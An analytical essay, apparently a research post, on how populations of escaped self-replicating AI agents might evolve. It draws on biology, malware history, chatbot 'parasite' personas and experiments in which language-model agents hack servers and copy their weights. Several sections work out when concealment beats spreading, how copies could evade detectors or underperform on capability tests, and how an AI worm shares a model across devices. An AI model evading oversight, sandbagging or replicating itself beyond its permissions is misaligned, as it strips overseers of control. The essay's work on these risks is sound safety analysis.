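Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, without AI assistance. In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Lopez reported 115 recorded cases and guessed that the real total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Almost nothing matched the pattern before January 2025, and cases rose sharply in April. Most began with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered through ChatGPT.

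In a typical case, a user reported having "awakened" a persona and began posting text it had written. Some posts contained "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Users also made "spores", collections of information that allowed a particular persona to continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later ChatGPT model, and they worked about half the time. One commenter reported that about a paragraph of a persona's text could make another model continue the character. Another reproduced a persona in several companies' chatbots, but found that models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it.

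Like the 45-instruction parasite in Tierra, a seed is small and relies on its hosts to reproduce. The seed is a short text, the chatbot supplies the language ability, and a person does the copying. Seeds are good evidence that a very short text can spread if its hosts provide nearly everything else it needs.

The evidence that seeds evolved is much weaker. Nobody traced the descendants of each seed or measured whether some versions spread faster because of their wording. Lopez found that the main themes had apparently arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own insights. If the themes did arise independently, many of the personas resembled one another because they came from the same model, not because one was copied from another. A commenter on a later post, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that training produced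 the personas' behaviour and that they have essentially no reproductive cycle for selection to act on.

The harm to users is also partly inferred. Lopez uses "parasite" only for personas that harm the user, and judges that most do, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. A commenter called that estimate deeply unsupported. Some cases involved psychosis, but Lopez describes these as exceptions and says many others were fairly benign.

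Lopez treats the persona as the agent in these cases. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that what gets copied is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona can be sincerely friendly while the text behind it spreads in a way that harms the user. Douglas expects different versions to specialise. Text that spreads through long private conversations needs a user who keeps functioning, but someone has to upload a text only once for it to spread through the training data of future models. If the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, Douglas would count that as evidence against strong selection.

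The wave weakened in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, though OpenAI restored the model a few days later after users campaigned for it. Someone who appears to be Lopez later wrote that only about half of the original cases were still active in December. Another commenter on Douglas's post thinks that the loss of GPT-4o stopped new cases from forming in large numbers. If that is right, the seeds depended heavily on one unusually receptive host.

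### Hosts that stop cooperating

The main weakness of any stripped-down replicator is that it depends on a host. The short RNA molecules could copy themselves only because Mills and colleagues supplied enzyme at every transfer. In Tierra, parasites died off whenever hosts became scarce, and the hosts evolved resistance. Hosts can lose even the bacteria that help them. Michalik and colleagues found *Vidania* in only 87 of the 149 planthopper species. Wherever both ancient bacteria were missing, they found fungi from a group known to replace such bacteria.

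An AI lineage's hosts would change much faster than insects do. A copy with only one method of survival would be as vulnerable as the quiet variant was when a provider closed the gap it used. In Avida, parasites came to perform more functions because their hosts kept evolving. Douglas suggests that rapid changes in models might favour extreme generalists or drive many lineages to extinction.

Boudry observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, so a lineage would probably not run out of computers. But a specialised copy needs a particular kind of computer, on which the flaw it exploits is still unpatched. Some hosts, such as household devices whose makers no longer issue updates, would stay suitable for a long time.

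Selection acts only on present conditions, however. If dropping a routine makes copies spread faster this month, the shorter variant becomes more common even if the routine would have saved it next year. Unstable hosts therefore limit how long stripped-down branches last more than they prevent them from arising. A broad, slower lineage might repeatedly produce narrow offshoots that multiply, fill one kind of host and die out when that host changes. On most days, most copies would then belong to narrow offshoots, even though only the broad lineage would survive for long.

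### Driven and passive trends

A population can produce increasingly complex members without any general pressure towards complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Scientific American* (1994) that this happened in the history of life. Life began near the minimum complexity for a living thing. Many lineages later became simpler, but they stayed within the existing range of complexity. A few became more complex and extended that range. Bacteria remained the most common form of life throughout.

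The biologist Daniel McShea distinguishes driven trends from passive ones. In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction. In a passive trend, they change in different directions, but there is a boundary on one side, so the range can widen only on the other. Horses show why an average can mislead. They are larger now than 55 million years ago, but their size barely changed for the first 35 million years. Then some lineages grew, some stayed much the same and others shrank.

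As an invented example, suppose every copy in a large population starts at the minimum complexity needed to survive. In each generation, a copy has a 40% chance of moving up one level and a 60% chance of moving down one, unless it is already at the minimum, where it can't move down. Eventually a third of the copies are at the minimum, and the median is one level above it. The most complex copy is likely to be about 23 levels above the minimum in a population of 10,000 and about 34 levels above it in a population of a million, but the median is the same in both. Maximum complexity can therefore keep rising as a population grows, even when the average change is towards simplicity.

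If moves up and down are equally likely, the median rises to about six levels above the minimum after 100 generations and 13 after 400, even though no force favours complexity. The most common levels are still the lowest ones. The capability prediction is about the median, so a rising median near the minimum would not be enough to show that selection favoured ability.

An escaped agent built on a good language model would start far above the minimum capability. At first, random changes could lower its descendants' capability as easily as raise it, so the median would stay near the ancestor's level unless something pushed it in one direction. Selection for lower costs could push it down, and careless edits could do so even without selection.

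Comparing parents with their offspring is the most direct way to tell the two kinds of trend apart. Palaeontologists can rarely identify a fossil's parent species, but investigators who recovered an AI lineage's files might reconstruct which copy came from which. If offspring scored higher than their parents at most levels of ability, even after subtracting borrowed capability, something would be driving capability upwards. The trend would be passive if gains and losses were about equally common except near the minimum, even if the best copy had become very capable.

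## When hiding beats spreading

A lineage can lose abilities even where nobody is looking for it. Where owners and security teams do look, detection adds to the removal rate *d*. A copy may be more likely to be detected if it has a larger footprint or is more active, and copying counts as activity. A copy that constantly searches for new machines and sends them large files gives people more to notice than one that does so twice a year.

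The variants that copy fastest may therefore also be the ones that owners remove fastest. Disease biologists have a well-developed theory of this trade-off in parasites, which often spread faster when they exploit a host harder but keep that host for less time.

### Virulence and transmission

Virulence is the harm that a parasite does to its host, and biologists often measure it as the extra risk of death. According to an old view, parasites evolve towards harmlessness because killing the host is self-defeating. bturtel applies this view to escaped AIs and expects them to lie low while nudging people to build more computers. In the early 1980s, Roy Anderson and Robert May showed that the old view holds only under special conditions. They measured a parasite's success by the number of hosts that one infected host goes on to infect when all the others are still susceptible:

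*R*₀ = *b*/(*m* + *v* + *r*).

Here *b* is the rate at which an infected host infects others. The infection ends when the host dies of the disease (at rate *v*), dies of something else (*m*) or recovers (*r*). If *v* could fall without changing the other rates, the mildest strain would always have the highest *R*₀. But a parasite that multiplies slowly may infect fewer hosts, which lowers *b*, or the immune system may clear it sooner, which raises *r*. *R*₀ can then be highest at an intermediate level of virulence.

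The standard example is myxoma virus, which Australian researchers released in 1950 to control wild rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reviews what followed. The original strain killed up to 99.8% of infected rabbits, usually within two weeks. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from the skin of a living rabbit, so a rabbit that died quickly infected few others. Slightly milder strains soon replaced the original in the field. For the next 30 years, most of the strains researchers collected killed between 70% and 95% of laboratory rabbits.

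In tests with mosquitoes, virus strains that killed 50–70% of rabbits spread best. A much milder strain spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems controlled it before enough virus had built up in the skin.

Anderson and May calculated that the virus's fitness peaked at intermediate virulence. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* explains that they assumed all strains were equally transmissible and considered only how long infections lasted. Virulent strains lasted longer in rabbits that survived, but fewer rabbits survived them. Eduardo Massad also found an intermediate optimum, using other data in which virulent strains were generally more transmissible. Because both analyses found an intermediate optimum, that finding is more secure than either explanation of it.

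The optimum shifted because the rabbits also evolved. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, the share of rabbits killed by the same strain fell from 90% to 26% over seven annual epidemics. The virus then changed again. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports first tests of five viruses from 2012 on ordinary laboratory rabbits, in which three of the viruses killed every rabbit they infected. The researchers interpret such viruses as the product of an arms race with resistant wild rabbits.

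The rabbit example is a reason not to assume that selection will make AI copies ever quieter. A copy that does almost nothing may be as unsuccessful as the mildest virus, and better defences may make aggressive copying worthwhile again. Myxoma virus also loses its host by killing it, whereas an AI copy seldom destroys the machine it runs on and loses it mainly when somebody notices the copy. A copy that became better at hiding could therefore use just as much of its machine's resources and still last longer.

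### Plentiful hosts and scarce hosts

*R*₀ predicts which strain wins in the long run, but a different strain may do better while an epidemic is young. Suppose two AI lineages compete for the same kind of machine. Each copy in the conspicuous lineage produces 0.9 new copies a week when every suitable machine is free, and owners remove copies at a rate of 0.5 a week. The quiet lineage copies at 0.5 and loses copies at 0.2. Copying slows as machines fill up, because an attempt succeeds only if it reaches a free one. If *f* is the share of suitable machines that are free, each lineage grows at the rate

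*bf* − *d*.

| Free machines | Growth of the conspicuous lineage, per week | Growth of the quiet lineage, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 56% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 0 |

The conspicuous lineage grows faster than the quiet one while more than three quarters of the machines are free. It stops growing when the free share falls to *d*/*b* = 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Below that, it shrinks, while the quiet lineage can keep growing until only 0.2/0.5 = 40% are free, so the quiet lineage displaces it.

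If each lineage starts on one machine in a thousand, the conspicuous copies outnumber the quiet ones by about three to one after fifteen weeks. The two are equally common around week 31, and by the end of the year nine copies in ten are quiet. An observer who watched only the first few months would conclude that selection favoured rapid, visible spread.

The calculation assumes that a machine becomes available again as soon as its owner removes a copy. If owners also repair the flaw that let the copy in, suitable machines become scarce sooner. Repairs prompted by the conspicuous lineage might also shut out the quiet one. But if new suitable machines appear so quickly that more than three quarters are always free, the conspicuous lineage stays ahead. bturtel's expectation that escaped AIs will copy slowly therefore applies better to a crowded population than to one that has just found a new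 kind of host.

Real lineages would have more than two possible levels of activity. Suppose that copying rises with footprint *u*, with diminishing returns, at a rate of 0.6√*u* a week. Detection removes copies at a rate of 0.1*u* a week, and unrelated causes remove them at 0.05 a week. When machines are plentiful, growth is fastest at a footprint of 9 units. When machines are scarce, selection favours the variant with the highest ratio of copying to total removal, which has a footprint of only 0.5 units.

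At that scarce-host optimum, losses to detection equal losses from other causes. If defenders become twice as good at spotting heavy use, the best footprint halves. But if they double the other losses by wiping machines on a schedule, regardless of what is running, the best footprint doubles, because staying unnoticed is worth less to a copy that will soon disappear anyway. Defences can therefore favour larger or smaller copies, depending on how closely they target heavy use.

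### A test with viruses in bacteria

*Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues, 2013) tested the switch from spreading to hiding with phage λ, a virus that infects *E. coli*. After entering a cell, λ can either multiply and burst it, releasing new viruses, or insert its genes into the cell's chromosome and pass to both daughter cells whenever the cell divides. *Evolution of temperate pathogens* calls a virus in this second state "functionally hidden" because only special techniques reveal it.

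The researchers had ordinary λ compete with a mutant that has a single change in the protein that keeps the virus dormant. The mutant inserts itself less often and bursts cells more often. An inserted virus also protects its cell against infection by other λ viruses.

They grew the bacteria in vessels with a steady flow of fresh nutrients. At the start, half the infected cells carried one strain and half carried the other. In four vessels 1% of the cells were infected, and in four others all of them were. Fluorescent markers distinguished the strains, and the researchers swapped the colours in half the vessels in case the markers affected the results.

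When 1% of cells were infected at the start, the virus infected nearly all the others in about ten hours. The mutant rapidly outnumbered ordinary λ, but its share began to fall after about seven hours. When every cell was already infected, the mutant's share fell from the beginning. A second experiment started with 1%, 10% or 99% of cells infected, and the mutant's peak was lower when that percentage was higher.

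Berngruber and colleagues had predicted all this from a model based on measured traits of the two strains, which makes the result much stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact. Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, later fitted an improved model to the same data. They showed that once nearly all cells are infected, how fast the mutant declines depends only on how much more often it leaves dormancy. Its advantage in infecting new cells no longer matters because hardly any are left.

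*The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports that most theoretical work predicts the same sequence, with higher virulence early in an epidemic and lower virulence later. The review also finds that theory and evidence in this field are poorly connected, which makes a controlled test especially useful. This test, which used two ready-made strains in a well-mixed liquid, shows that the supply of hosts can reverse selection between spreading and hiding. How often that would happen among AI lineages depends on how quickly suitable machines fill up and how quickly new ones appear.

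λ also has a way to avoid being permanently committed to either strategy. When several viruses enter one cell together, they are more likely to insert themselves than to burst it. Several arrivals at once usually mean that uninfected cells are scarce, so dormancy is then the better choice. An AI lineage with a similar rule would spread through a new kind of host and go quiet when most of its attempts to copy failed. It could outcompete both lineages in the example above. Such a rule needs only a count of recent failures, which is well within the ability of a very simple program.

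### The malware record

Malware shows how conspicuous and inconspicuous programs fare on real networks. The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes.

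A program with a very small file can still have an enormous footprint. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that each infected machine tried to infect others as fast as its connection allowed, making about 4,000 attempts a second on average in the early phase. The traffic saturated networks, put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights. It even slowed the worm's own growth, because copies were competing for the same connections.

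Within an hour, many network operators had begun to block the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise. The filters contained the disruption but came too late to limit the number of infected machines. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. By the ten-minute mark, almost no vulnerable machines remained uninfected, so further attempts to spread could add very few hosts, and they drew attention to every machine the worm occupied.

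Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, lasted far longer. In early 2011 it was still on more than five million computers. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million infected machines six years after defenders had taken over the worm's control channel, even though its creators had abandoned it. The median clean-up rate across countries was 0.009, which means 37% fewer infected machines after a year, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *vintage botnets* (pewpewpew, 2015).

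Conficker was among the best-known worms of its time, and an industry group worked specifically to stop it. The group considered its inability to clean infected computers its biggest failure. Specialists could see the infections, but only the owners could remove them, and many owners had no reason to act. So a copy is protected when whoever can delete it doesn't know about it or doesn't care, which may have little to do with how visible it is to experts.

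Industrial computers are an extreme case. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that security teams still find old, widespread malware in Windows systems that run critical infrastructure. Companies often discover the infections when they install network monitoring there for the first time in years. Mozi, which spreads among internet-connected household devices, is still active more than two years after a late-2023 update that should have dismantled it.

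Cryptocurrency miners face the trade-off more directly. Criminals install them on other people's computers, and the more processing a miner does, the more it earns. Some miners limit their processor use so that the owner is less likely to notice a slow machine or a high bill. In a hypothetical case, a miner that runs at full power and lasts ten days does ten days' worth of work, while one that runs at 30% and lasts two months does eighteen days' worth. The limit raises total earnings only if it extends the miner's life by a larger factor than it cuts daily earnings. On a machine that nobody checks, it would only reduce income.

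The time it takes to detect intruders in company networks varies widely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, went undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases. These figures can be converted into rough weekly detection rates by assuming that the chance of discovery stays constant.

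| Case | Time until half are found or gone | Approximate rate per week |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 | 14 days until discovery | 0.35 |
| Espionage intrusions | 122 days until discovery | 0.04 |
| Conficker, after its authors abandoned it | about 540 days until clean-up | 0.009 |

The rate for all intrusions lies between the 0.2 and 0.5 assumed for the two invented lineages, while the other rates are much lower. True discovery rates are probably lower still, since undiscovered intrusions can't be investigated. At Conficker's clean-up rate, the quiet lineage could keep growing as long as just 2% of suitable machines were free.

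The conspicuous lineage would benefit even more from such neglect. If owners removed its copies at the same low rate, it would need only 1% of machines to be free and would displace the quiet lineage instead. Stealth is an advantage only where somebody removes conspicuous copies faster than quiet ones. On old industrial systems and forgotten household devices, the faster-copying lineage could win even when hosts are scarce, unless its copies disrupt their hosts badly enough to end the neglect.

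Human authors did the selecting in all these cases, and their aims differ. A spy needs months of access, while someone who locks files for ransom has to reveal the attack to get paid. Kutscher describes criminal groups that seek immediate impact and espionage groups that want extreme persistence. The short median therefore reflects what many criminals want as well as how good defenders are.

Conficker after its abandonment comes closer to persistence without human upkeep, but it still provides little evidence about inherited traits. The copies that survived until 2015 probably did so mostly because owners neglected the infected machines, and a copy cannot pass on that luck. The malware record is good evidence about how long programs can remain on various kinds of host, but not about what selection would do to a population whose members varied.

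### How much ability hiding takes

A case from Avida suggests that at least one kind of concealment requires almost no general ability. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it among unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs. The case matters because if stealth required general ability, selection for stealth would also raise capability, and the two predictions would no longer conflict.

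Charles Ofria wanted to study how Avida's programs adapt to harmful mutations while keeping them from evolving to copy faster. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

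Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to detect those inputs and stop copying, so a fast mutant appeared not to copy and passed the test. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but copying rates kept improving. Programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the main environment. Ofria stopped the improvement by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

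Some variants of these programs happened to stop when they received a particular input, and the test removed their competitors. This required no awareness of being tested. The concealment also let them copy faster, whereas the quiet lineage in the earlier example had to copy slowly to keep its removal rate low. Where detection depends on one fixed test, a lineage may be able to avoid this trade-off altogether.

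The set-up made this unusually easy because every mutant faced the same test, so even a slight tendency to pass it brought an immediate benefit. An AI lineage in the wild would meet many owners and many detectors, and some detectors would never examine it. A trick that worked against one detector might spread slowly, or fail against the next. Still, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* suggests that concealment may not need planning or a model of the observer.

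The skill a copy needs depends on how it hides. It can hide by staying inactive, using little compute and making few attempts to spread. This takes hardly any skill, as dormant λ shows, and a single edit to an agent's prompt or code might be enough. An inactive copy earns nothing and leaves few descendants, but in a crowded population it gives up little by staying inactive. Selection for inactivity would probably leave general capability flat or let it decline.

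A copy can also hide by imitating legitimate activity. It can then use a lot of compute and stay in regular contact with people, as long as its behaviour looks normal for that host. North Korean workers who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities hide this way, and in Kutscher's figures they went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, the same as spies. They are active every day, and they stay employed partly because they can do the work. An AI agent in that position would need to write acceptable code, answer colleagues' questions and deal with unexpected requests. Selection for that kind of stealth could raise general capability, or at least stop it from falling.

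Imitation does not always require broad ability. A stick insect knows nothing about plants, but its disguise works because twigs look much the same everywhere. Similarly, a copy on one kind of host with a predictable routine could need only a fixed imitation. Ability becomes useful when normal activity differs from host to host, or when observers respond and ask questions. Kutscher advises companies to look for departures from their usual patterns of activity instead of relying on fixed signs of known attacks. If defenders follow that advice, a copy that needs to be active would have to learn what is usual for each host. But such defences would also favour inactivity, because a copy that does very little would barely disturb the usual pattern.

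Running a capable model also takes compute, which an owner may notice. Selection is therefore most likely to favour imitation where hosts already run large AI workloads, so one more would not stand out, or where copies have to earn money and cannot stay idle. It favours inactivity on small devices and wherever a copy can survive for years without doing anything.

Selection for concealment would also make the two predictions harder to test. Suppose defenders test suspicious agents and delete those that show dangerous ability. Copies that do badly on these tests would survive more often, whether they lack the ability or only fail to show it. Harris similarly concludes that deception can spread among AIs that design their own successors if it increases fitness. Investigators who later measured the median copy might find flat or falling scores even though the population's real ability had risen.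 Varying the test would help, as it did in Avida, but random inputs alone did not solve Ofria's problem. Investigators would also need records of what the copies had achieved on their hosts, where low performance would have left them with fewer resources or descendants.

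## How much capability a small replicator can carry or borrow

Both predictions depend on how much compute a capable agent needs. In the worked example of Lande and Arnold's equation, selection against compute use lowered capability only because the two were correlated.

In current AI systems, the strength of this correlation depends on where an agent's model runs and how much ability developers can fit into a model of a given size.

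### What moves to the new host

An escaped agent can copy its model's weights to a new host along with its prompt, code and notes. It can also copy only the prompt, code and notes, and download the weights again from a public site. Or it can copy a few text files that set its character and aims, and send every question to a model it rents over the internet. This last kind of agent is sometimes called a personality self-replicator, because public code and a commercial model supply everything except its identity.

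| What moves | Where the model runs | Main costs | What could stop many copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, prompt, code and notes | On the host | Memory, processing and a large transfer | Nothing central, so people have to clean each host |
| Prompt, code and notes | On the host, after a download | Memory, processing and a large download | Withdrawing the public weights, which stops new copies but not existing ones |
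| A few text files | On a provider's servers | A bill for each answer | The provider closing accounts or blocking requests |

A renting agent takes very little time or bandwidth to copy. At 100 megabits per second, the 60-gigabyte model in the earlier example took 80 minutes to transfer, while 100 kilobytes of text takes less than a hundredth of a second. Finding somewhere to run the new copy would take far longer than copying it. Biologists use the term r-selection for conditions that favour many offspring that each take little to produce over a few that each take a lot. If renting agents found a way to support themselves, they would probably fill every available place soon after the first one arrived. They would also try out variants quickly, since an agent can rewrite its own description and start the new version within minutes.

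As in the agent-evolution experiments, however, the base model limits how capable an agent can become by editing itself. All the copies may also depend on one company. The chatbot personas seem to have declined when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and a provider that tried to remove a lineage could do more damage. An agent that rents its model could protect itself by using several providers or by keeping a small downloaded model as a backup, though the backup would probably be much less capable.

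A renting agent's compute use on the host is almost unrelated to its ability, so an owner who deletes programs that use a lot of processing would not be selecting against capable renters. The agent pays for greater ability through its model bill. At an invented price of $3 per million tokens, an agent that processes five million tokens a day pays $105 a week, about half of what the blog-writing agent in *Self-Sovereign Agent* earned. The agent can afford a better model at four times the price only if the extra ability brings in more money or somebody else is paying.

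### Copying weights in the laboratory

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks covering parts of replication, such as obtaining resources and staying on a machine for a long time. The models succeeded at many parts, but the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication.

For *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) built agents on 32 models. They asked each agent, in ten separate trials, to make a running copy of itself on another device, which it could already access. The agent had to transfer the weights and code, install missing software, start the model and start a new agent that could answer requests. The copy also had to keep working if the original stopped, so the researchers mainly chose models with public weights.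 A copy that calls a company's model depends on the company's servers and stops working when the company turns them off.

Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each model had only ten trials, so these rates are rough. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%.

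General ability and replication also rose together. No model with an average score of 39 or less on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, copied itself. Even if selection favours stealth, agents that copy their own weights onto unfamiliar machines would need a minimum level of general ability, because branches that fell below it would leave no descendants. This minimum does not apply to a program that always meets the same kind of host, as the Slammer worm did.

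Pan and colleagues helped their agents a great deal by giving them access to the target. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of an earlier paper by the same team, accepts that the agents in that paper copied their weights and code and adapted to errors, but adds that this fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

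Air, Volkov and colleagues removed that help in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Their agents had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, then install a working model and agent there. The table gives success rates on the first server. Many models refused some attempts, so the last column counts refusals as failures.

| Model directing the attempt | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all attempts |
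|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, but the copy it leaves behind runs on the Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts on the same server. A lineage founded by Opus 4.6 would therefore lose most of its ability to replicate after one generation.

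Suppose each copy makes one attempt a week, so that *b* equals the success rate. A lineage running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would then grow only if it lost less than 16% of its copies each week. The limit would be 25% on Qwen3.6-27B and 45% on a model as good as Opus 4.6. Changing the base model could turn a shrinking lineage into a growing one without any change to its prompt, code or notes.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. In a larger set of tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The decline does not show that copies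 degrade, because the servers had different flaws, and Air and colleagues found that copies mostly kept the original's abilities. But at those rates, three successes in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries if each copy had only one attempt.

The agent already knew the location of every server in these tests, and each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The servers also had data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few neglected devices have.

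### A worm that shares its model

Copies on weak devices can use a model that runs on a stronger machine nearby. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that does this and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines. The machines included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and the researchers had given them common security flaws. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed a public language model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their prompts to that model.

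Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide or reduce its network traffic, so the results show how far such a worm can spread through vulnerable machines, but not how long it would last if their owners were looking for it.

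In a population like this, most copies could have a very small footprint while a few large ones ran a model that the rest shared. That complicates the proposed test of the median copy. A small copy tested by itself would score almost nothing because it has no model, but when connected to a neighbour that runs the model, it would score as well as that neighbour. Since the lineage installed and maintains the shared model, it seems fairer to test the copies with the connection in place. Those scores would not show that the small copies could do little if they lost contact with every machine running the model.

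The worm also shows that some of an agent's ability can come from outside its model's weights. Earlier researchers had found that models that run on a single graphics processor were too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues think these models can reason well enough but lack specialised knowledge, so they built a scaffold that supplied relevant facts when the model needed them. The worm also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended.

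Facts stored as text are easy to copy, so a lineage could inherit a scaffold like this and manage with a smaller model. But the researchers designed this scaffold for breaking into computers. The worm's success is good evidence that a small model can become very effective in one field, and much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar tasks.

### Models on television boxes

Zhou and Freeman looked at still smaller sizes to ask whether household devices could support a replicator. Their study for Anthropic combined several separate experiments.

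In one test, 15 Android television boxes ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box could hold the model, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 34,000 a day. If installing a new copy took 50,000 tokens of output, generating them would take about a day and a half. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a replicator on such devices would double its numbers in days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become a million in two months if it never ran out of hosts and nobody removed any copies.

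Even a very large population would have little computing power in total. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports the researchers' estimate that two million devices, about the number the Kimwolf botnet infected at its peak, could run 133,000 copies of the model at once. Their combined output would match that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors.

In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight.

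The test closest to full replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger public model, directed a worm that had to find the other machines, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. The worm reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other public model in the test completed the sequence. As in the hardware test, the worm installed Llama 3.1 8B on the machines, so its descendants carried a small model but still relied on GLM-5.2, running on a separate server, to spread.

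Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his reasons: the researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index lists similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound because the machines required no login, and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

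Kurtzer is right that nobody demonstrated a small model copying itself from device to device. The objection about instructions matters less here because it concerns whether an AI would start to spread unprompted. A lineage could also begin with a criminal's prompt, which its copies would inherit. The use of open machines is a more serious problem for the forecast, because the difficulty of getting into secured machines would lower *b* by an unknown amount.

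In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a much smaller model at home, on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that was already controlling household devices. The model was a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, compressed to a 768-megabyte file. It generated about 13 tokens a second, more than thirty times as fast as the large model on the television boxes, while the computer continued its normal work.

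The model passed six of eight simple checks. It correctly interpreted "about a third" as a brightness of 33, but put the command in a format that its instructions ruled out. It also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of three devices. A version with 4 billion parameters needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the computer had only 3 free. Six prompts on one evening are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they illustrate the choice a lineage faces on such devices. It can use a model that fits on one machine and makes elementary mistakes, or spread a more capable model over many machines and run very slowly.

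At the other extreme, Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model would fill the memory of more than 600 television boxes. So for copies that run their own models, footprint and capability are still closely linked at any one time.

### Ability per parameter

The link between size and capability weakens as developers get more ability out of models of the same size. Air and colleagues tested two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, an older one and its successor. The older model gained full control of the server in 36% of 25 attempts but never produced a working copy. The newer one gained control in 81% of 31 attempts and produced a working copy in 13%. The difference in working copies could be due to chance, but the difference in gaining control probably is not.

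Qwen3.6-27B also did better than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has more than four times as many parameters. The smaller model needs much less memory and fits on one processor instead of two, but it does more calculation per token because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters each time, while the larger model uses only about 10 billion. The best model for a lineage to run might therefore differ between a device with little memory and one with a slow processor.

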